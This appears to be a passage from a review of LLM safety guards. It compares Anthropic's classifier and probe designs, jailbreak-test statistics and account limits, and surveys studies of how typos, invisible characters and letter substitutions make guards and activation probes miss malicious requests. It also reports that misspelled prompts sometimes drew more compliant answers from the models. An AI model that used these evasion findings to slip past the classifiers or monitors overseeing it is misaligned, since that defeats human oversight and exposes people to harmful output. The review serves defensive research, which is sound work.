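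The researchers' first fix was an exchange classifier, which checks each part of the answer together with the question. It was more robust than the previous system but needed 50% more computation. They then used a classifier that needs less computation to check every exchange, and sent only the suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more. In the final version, the first check is a probe on Claude's own activations.

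Simple arithmetic reproduces the eightfold saving in compute that Cunningham and colleagues report. Suppose the classifier that needs more compute uses 1 unit per exchange. In the two-stage system, the lighter classifier uses about a third of a unit and passes on about 10 percent of exchanges, so the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5 percent, so the average is about 0.055 units, or about an eighth as much.

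The next table compares the four systems. A serious break is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unrestricted model would give.

| System | Added computation (previous system = 100) | Serious breaks | Attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous system | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
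| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The 3.5 percent is relative to the computation the previous system added, not the computation needed to run Claude. If the previous system added about 24 percent, as in the 2025 paper, the new one would add less than 1 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues emphasise that refusals fell from 0.38 to 0.05 percent. Their table suggests a smaller improvement, because their own version of the previous system already refused only 0.073 percent of ordinary traffic. The final system also refused slightly more traffic than the two intermediate ones, and its clearest advantage is that it needs less compute.

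The falling rates are weaker evidence of greater robustness than they appear. At the previous system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious breaks on average. If breaks occurred independently, the chance of seeing one or none would still be about 12 percent. The tests also used different Claude models behind the guard, and in some cases different questions and rewards.

Testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in 1,736 hours. Paid testers hadn't found one for the two-classifier system either, but outside experts later did, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a failed search by one group of testers is limited evidence that no universal jailbreak exists.

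### How the probe learns from whole conversations

A probe has to score an answer while Claude is still producing it, but the training labels apply to whole exchanges. If a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same sentence, ordinary training pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that sentence, even though the sentence is harmless in both.

To avoid this, the researchers first averaged the probe's raw scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, so that a single odd token couldn't trigger a flag. In training, they then weighted each position t by e^(z_t) divided by the sum of e^z over all positions, where z is the averaged score. If an answer has three positions with averaged scores of −4, −2 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.007 and 0.992, so the position that looks most harmful has nearly all the effect on training. A harmless beginning therefore has little influence even if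 the exchange is labelled harmful. But if one passage in a harmless exchange scores high, it gets a large weight and training strongly corrects its score.

On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human tests, with the texts cut to at most 20,000 tokens, about 1.4 percent of attacks succeeded against the best probe. The probe did better than the small classifier it was meant to replace and almost as well as the larger one, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Cunningham and colleagues report one overall rate for these attacks, so the result doesn't show how well probes detect attacks that use typos.

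Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone, because they made different mistakes. Kurita and colleagues saw something similar in 2019 when they averaged BERT's scores with those of a model trained to restore misspelled words. In Anthropic's system, adding a second model no longer doubles the computation, because the probe uses numbers Claude has already produced.

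### Repeated attempts and account limits

Hosseini and colleagues had also proposed temporarily blocking users who failed the threshold several times. Meta comes close to this idea in its fact sheets. It says the first Prompt Guard helps identify repeat attackers, because less motivated attackers tend to fall back on common, easily detected methods. For the second version, it recommends monitoring to find "bad actors and patterns of misuse". Both statements are about detection, so an operator would still have to decide when to limit or suspend an account.

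Anthropic's tests suggest that such limits could help. The testers of the final system made about 114 attempts an hour, a rate few ordinary users would reach, and found one serious break in 198,000 attempts. They could continue after the classifiers blocked them, so the results describe attackers who made far more attempts than a service needs to allow. Sharma and colleagues also recommend monitoring for new jailbreaks and patching weaknesses quickly.

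A low false-alarm rate makes account limits more practical. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.05 percent of requests from an honest user who sends 50 a day. That user gets one false alarm every 40 days on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of three in one day is about 1 in 400,000, so three flags would be a good reason to review the account. The errors won't be independent for a chemist who asks similar questions all day, and a rule that suspended accounts automatically would affect such users most. The same rule would have suspended almost every user of the prototype, which refused 44 percent of traffic.

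Limits on attempts work best when every attempt has to go through an account. Meta lets anyone download Prompt Guard and acknowledges that attackers can use the open model to develop inputs that mislead it. They can do this on their own computers, where no operator sees the failed attempts.

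## Misspelled text: what large models read and what their detectors miss

Early toxicity classifiers missed "stuipd" because they couldn't recognise it as "stupid". Large language models can usually understand misspelled words, and a chatbot can normally answer a question that contains three typos. But recent experiments suggest that detectors built on these models often miss misspelled abuse.

### Invisible characters after every letter

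In *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to stop people from copying online exam questions into chatbots. They inserted one, two or three invisible characters after every visible character in a question. A candidate sees the normal question, but the model receives single letters separated by meaningless tokens. The table shows the percentage of school-level maths problems that each of five models solved. The number in a model's name is its parameter count in billions, and Qwen was run without its reasoning mode.

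| Model | Normal text | One inserted | Two inserted | Three inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4 | 88.5 | 80.0 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.8 | 66.3 | 34.3 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 94.1 | 43.4 | 4.7 | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

DeepSeek-Reasoner still solved most of the problems when three of every four characters were noise. Larger models handled the noise better than smaller ones in the same family, but results also differed between families. Llama 3.1 70B did much worse than Qwen3-30B on noisy text, although the two were almost equally good on normal text.

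This is a problem for a guard that comes from a different family than the model it protects. A Llama-based guard in front of DeepSeek-Reasoner might fail to read a request that DeepSeek-Reasoner understands. An operator can close this particular gap by deleting invisible characters before the guard receives the text. Visible symbols such as asterisks lowered accuracy even more in this study, but a filter can't delete them as safely.

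The inserted characters both break words into single letters and add noise. To separate the two effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave some models normal text with every letter as its own token. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell only from 95.6 to 93.0 percent, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 93.6 to 88.3. The smallest models did much worse, with Qwen3-1.7B falling from 85.3 to 58.6 percent and Qwen3-0.6B from 58.9 to 24.0. Broken-up words, which caused BERT a lot of trouble, are therefore a minor problem for large models, and most of the damage in the table comes from the noise. Prompt Guard 2 is smaller than any of these models, though its task is simpler than solving maths problems.

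When Qwen3-30B wrote out a cleaned version of the problem, it produced whole words, which is evidence against the researchers' first guess that models spot the pattern and copy out the real letters one at a time. Its accuracy also fell as the text got longer, whereas a fixed rule for skipping characters would work at any length. A long, irrelevant introduction cut its accuracy from 43.4 to 5.2 percent on text with one inserted character, but by less than a point on normal text.

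Zhuo and colleagues therefore suggest "implicit denoising", in which the model gives the real characters more and more weight from layer to layer and recovers the meaning before producing any output. They found that some attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier tokens to use, mostly selected real characters. They didn't switch these heads off to see whether accuracy fell, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

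Writing out the clean text helped. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with one inserted character rose from 43.4 to 66.0 percent when the prompt told it to remove the noise first, and to 78.8 percent when the prompt included a worked example. A guard that answers with a single word can't do this. Rewriting suspicious text before judging it might make a guard more accurate, but it would also make it slower, and the study didn't test guards.

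### How much size helps with ordinary typos

Few people put a symbol after every letter. Realistic typos lowered accuracy by 2.3 percentage points on average over 1,172 questions, according to *perturber* (2026), which describes a tool for altering test questions.

Larger models seem to handle misspellings better, up to a point. *FLUKE* (2025) altered maths problems for three sizes of Llama 3.1. Its measure of the harm from spelling changes fell from 10 percent at 8 billion parameters to 2 percent at both 70 billion and 405 billion. For negation, which Perspective also handled badly, the figures were 22, 17 and 18 percent, so size helped little with this harder problem. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), small Gemma models lost 9.9 percent of their performance at a typo rate of 10 percent, while large ones lost 3.7 percent.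 *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) put typos into up to 16 tokens of questions that each model had previously answered correctly. Larger models lost less accuracy than smaller ones, but still lost some.

*LANTERN* (2026), by contrast, finds no clear correlation between size and robustness. The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because the models *LANTERN* discusses include Llama versions with 1 and 8 billion parameters, and the big improvement in *FLUKE* came above 8 billion. Many guards have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so they are in the range where the benefit of size is least certain.

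### Polish tweets with altered words

These studies mostly asked models to solve problems. *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models* (Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn, 2025) tested models on classifying Polish texts, including tweets that might contain cyberbullying. The researchers used a small classifier to find the words that mattered most and altered one to ten of them. The table shows how often a language model's correct verdict on a tweet became wrong, averaged over the number of altered words.

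| Change | Bielik 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing accents and similar marks | 8.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
| Common Polish spelling mistakes | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.8% |
| Swapped letters | 36.0% | 21.3% | 12.7% |
| Inserted letters | 44.1% | 33.5% | 15.9% |
| Neighbouring keys | 45.2% | 34.8% | 14.8% |

Chrabąszcz and colleagues conclude that Mistral handles missing accents and spelling mistakes well but is vulnerable to other changes, such as inserted letters. On these tweets, the other two models also handle missing accents and spelling mistakes better than the other changes. This is probably because many Poles leave out accents online and make these spelling mistakes, so the models saw plenty of both in training. On a set of contract clauses, however, missing accents alone reversed 21.9 percent of Llama's correct verdicts.

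Many of the errors on tweets must be false alarms. One of the small classifiers failed to learn the task and gave every tweet the same label, which was right for 86.6 percent of the 1,000 test tweets. If that label was "harmless", as seems almost certain, only 134 tweets were harmful. Mistral classified about 820 tweets correctly before the changes, and inserting letters made it misclassify about 275 of those. At most 134 of these can be missed abuse, so at least about 140 were harmless tweets that Mistral now flagged, which suggests that odd spelling itself made it more likely to flag a tweet.

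### How a typo can turn off a probe

An activation probe could benefit from a language model's ability to understand misspelled messages. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested whether it does in *Latent Undertow*. They trained probes to classify a user's message as harmless or malicious, using 168,440 texts from 29 public datasets. About a third of the texts were malicious, a category that includes jailbreaks, harmful requests and scams. The simplest probe is linear and reads only the activation at the end of the user's message.

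David and colleagues used two patterns of typing errors. The clustered pattern changes an average of 3.3 characters per message, mostly near the end, and combines wrong keys, misplaced capitals and punctuation slips. The scattered pattern puts a wrong keystroke in every second word. They describe the scattered pattern as a stress test and don't claim that either pattern matches the errors of real users.

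As a check on whether the language models still understood the messages, they each answered 50 harmless and 50 malicious prompts with and without the errors. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the answers. The table gives the share it judged equivalent, first for harmless prompts and then for malicious ones.

| Language model | Clustered errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 82% / 82% | 50% / 63% |
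| Qwen3-8B | 96% / 88% | 68% / 76% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 92% / 86% | 74% / 63% |

The answers were equivalent in 76.6 percent of cases, but the model still interpreted the prompt as the same request in 94.6 percent. The second figure matters more for the probe, which is supposed to detect what the user wants. The paper's claim that ordinary typos leave the answers substantively unchanged is slightly overstated for Llama, the only model on which the researchers tested probes. Heavy errors could also weaken a model's safety training. Of 294 pairs of answers to malicious prompts, 27 differed in whether the model refused. In 15 of these, the misspelled prompt got the more compliant answer, mostly when the errors were scattered.

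A typo can make a probe fail even when the language model doesn't. Suppose a probe flags a message when the cosine of the angle between the message's activation and a fixed direction exceeds 0.4. A malicious message has an activation at 60° to that direction, so the cosine is 0.50 and the probe flags it. If a typo moves the activation to 75°, the cosine drops to 0.26 and the probe misses the message. The language model may still give the same answer, because it uses activations at many positions and layers, while the probe uses only this one.

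Whether the probe still flags the message depends on both the direction and the size of the turn. If the activation had turned 15° sideways, neither towards the fixed direction nor away from it, the cosine would be 0.50 × cos 15° = 0.48 and the probe would still flag the message. A sideways turn of 50° would lower the cosine to 0.32, so a large enough turn can stop the probe from flagging the message even if the turn is unrelated to the direction that the probe measures.

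The cosine in the example is a fair approximation of what real linear probes compute, which is w·h + b. David and colleagues found that typos hardly changed the length of the activation h, so the score depends almost entirely on the angle. In all three models, one wrong keystroke rotated the activation at the misspelled token by an average of 43° to 56°, depending on the model and layer. For comparison, the activations at the ends of different prompts were 34.6° apart on average in Llama.

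These large turns faded quickly, with the effect below 15 percent of its original size about ten tokens later. A wrong key ten tokens before the end turned the final activation by only 4.7°, while the worst single punctuation error, right at the end, turned it by 26.4°. So a probe at the end of a message usually receives an activation that has turned by less than 43° to 56°, and a typo does the most damage close to the position that the probe reads.

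With clustered errors, the linear probe's detection rate for malicious messages fell from 97.4 to 85.4 percent at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. AUC-ROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, because most scores stayed where they were and a minority dropped sharply. An operator could lower the threshold to catch 96.7 percent of the misspelled malicious messages, but the false-alarm rate would rise from 1 to 5 percent.

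### Where the probe reads

David and colleagues compared five probe designs. The table gives the loss in detection, in percentage points, at a 1 percent false-alarm rate.

| What the probe reads | Clustered errors | Scattered errors |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Average of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| All tokens, averaged equally | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, with learned weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
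| All tokens, using the highest values | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Reading more than one token removed almost all the damage from clustered errors. A more complex probe at the last token lost 12.5 points, no better than the linear one, so the problem was where the probe read. Scattered errors are harder to avoid. If half the words contain a typo, an average that weights all tokens equally includes every disturbed activation, while the last two designs can rely more on the undisturbed ones. Anthropic's probe averages its scores over 16 neighbouring tokens, which should protect it from a single typo, but David and colleagues didn't test that design.

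They also tried two repairs that keep the linear probe. The first, adversarial training with random combinations of typing errors, raised detection on misspelled messages from 85.4 to 93.8 percent, with no loss on normal text. As in the 2018 study of hate-speech classifiers, the training and test errors were mostly of the same types, though the exact combinations differed.

The second repair works because the disturbance fades. After the user's message, the system adds a fixed, neutral text of about 30 tokens, and the probe reads the activation at the end of it. The system discards the extra text and lets the language model answer from the original point, so the user never notices. It can reuse the model's stored calculations for the message, which keeps the delay under 4 milliseconds for a single request. With a probe retrained for the new position, detection was 99.3 percent on normal text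 and 98.7 percent on text with clustered errors.

This repair doesn't solve the probe's bigger problem with unfamiliar data. David and colleagues retrained the linear probe repeatedly, each time leaving out one dataset and testing on it. On the seven datasets with both harmless and malicious texts, it caught an average of only 38.9 percent of malicious messages without added typos, at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The added text raised this to 47.2 percent. Clustered errors then lowered detection by 4.5 points with the added text and 3.5 without it, so the near-immunity to typos didn't carry over. Unfamiliar data reduced detection from 97.4 to 38.9 percent, a much larger drop than any the typos caused.

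An attacker could choose the typos more carefully. David and colleagues cite a study in which altering the harmful keywords in requests lowered probe accuracy from about 95 to about 80 percent on four open models. They see their own scattered errors as an easy attack too, because anyone can make typos without access to the model.

### Full guards and misspelled Polish

*Latent Undertow* covers only probes, so it doesn't show what happens to a full guard that processes the text itself. Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues (2025) tested full guards in *PL-Guard*. They collected 900 Polish texts, 700 of them unsafe, and made 1 to 20 small random changes to each, such as missing accents, wrong keys and swapped letters. The table gives macro-averaged F1 for separating safe from unsafe texts. A guard that labeled every text unsafe would score 0.44.

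| Guard | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| HerBERT, trained on PL-Guard data | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, trained on the same data | 0.889 | 0.782 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B, as released | 0.840 | 0.753 |
| WildGuard | 0.766 | 0.675 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 0.924 | 0.882 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-Smol (a smaller version) | 0.745 | 0.665 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, prompted as a guard | 0.690 | 0.703 |
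| GPT-4.1-mini, prompted as a guard | 0.810 | 0.741 |
| GPT-4.1, prompted as a guard | 0.812 | 0.559 |

HerBERT, a Polish relative of BERT, is much smaller than Llama Guard, yet it lost 1.4 points, while Llama Guard lost 10.7 with the same extra training. The comparison is reasonably fair to Llama Guard, since the human annotators started from labels that Llama Guard had proposed. But HerBERT lost 5.6 points when its training included two further datasets, and it did badly on English translations of the texts.

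Size helped in the PolyGuard family, where the larger version lost about half as much as the smaller one. The reverse was true in the GPT-4.1 family, where the full model lost 25 points. It lost about 30 with each of two other prompts, so an unlucky prompt doesn't explain the drop. GPT-4.1 can presumably read Polish with a few typos, which suggests that it understood the texts but misjudged whether they were safe. This is a guess, because the paper doesn't explain the drop and F1 doesn't distinguish between passing more unsafe texts and flagging more safe ones. Pinneri and Louizos also found that size didn't reliably predict consistency when they paraphrased answers.

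Training a guard on the right disguises can matter more than its size. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), a paper on a Russian-language guard, reports that an early version missed 67.5 percent of harmful requests under one letter-substitution disguise. Its training examples had used slightly different substitutions. After the developers corrected these and rebalanced the disguised examples, a guard of the same size missed 12.5 percent. The paper cautions that the two versions also differed in other ways, so the correction may not account for all of the improvement.

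The improved guard also treated disguised text as a warning sign, flagging 1.6 percent of normal harmless requests but 13.9 percent of altered ones. The alterations were often heavier than everyday typos, so the false alarm rate for ordinary users would probably be lower than 13.9 percent. But David and colleagues cite an estimate that over 40 percent of real messages to language models contain typing or grammar mistakes, and a guard that is more likely to flag misspelled text will sometimes block people who just type badly.
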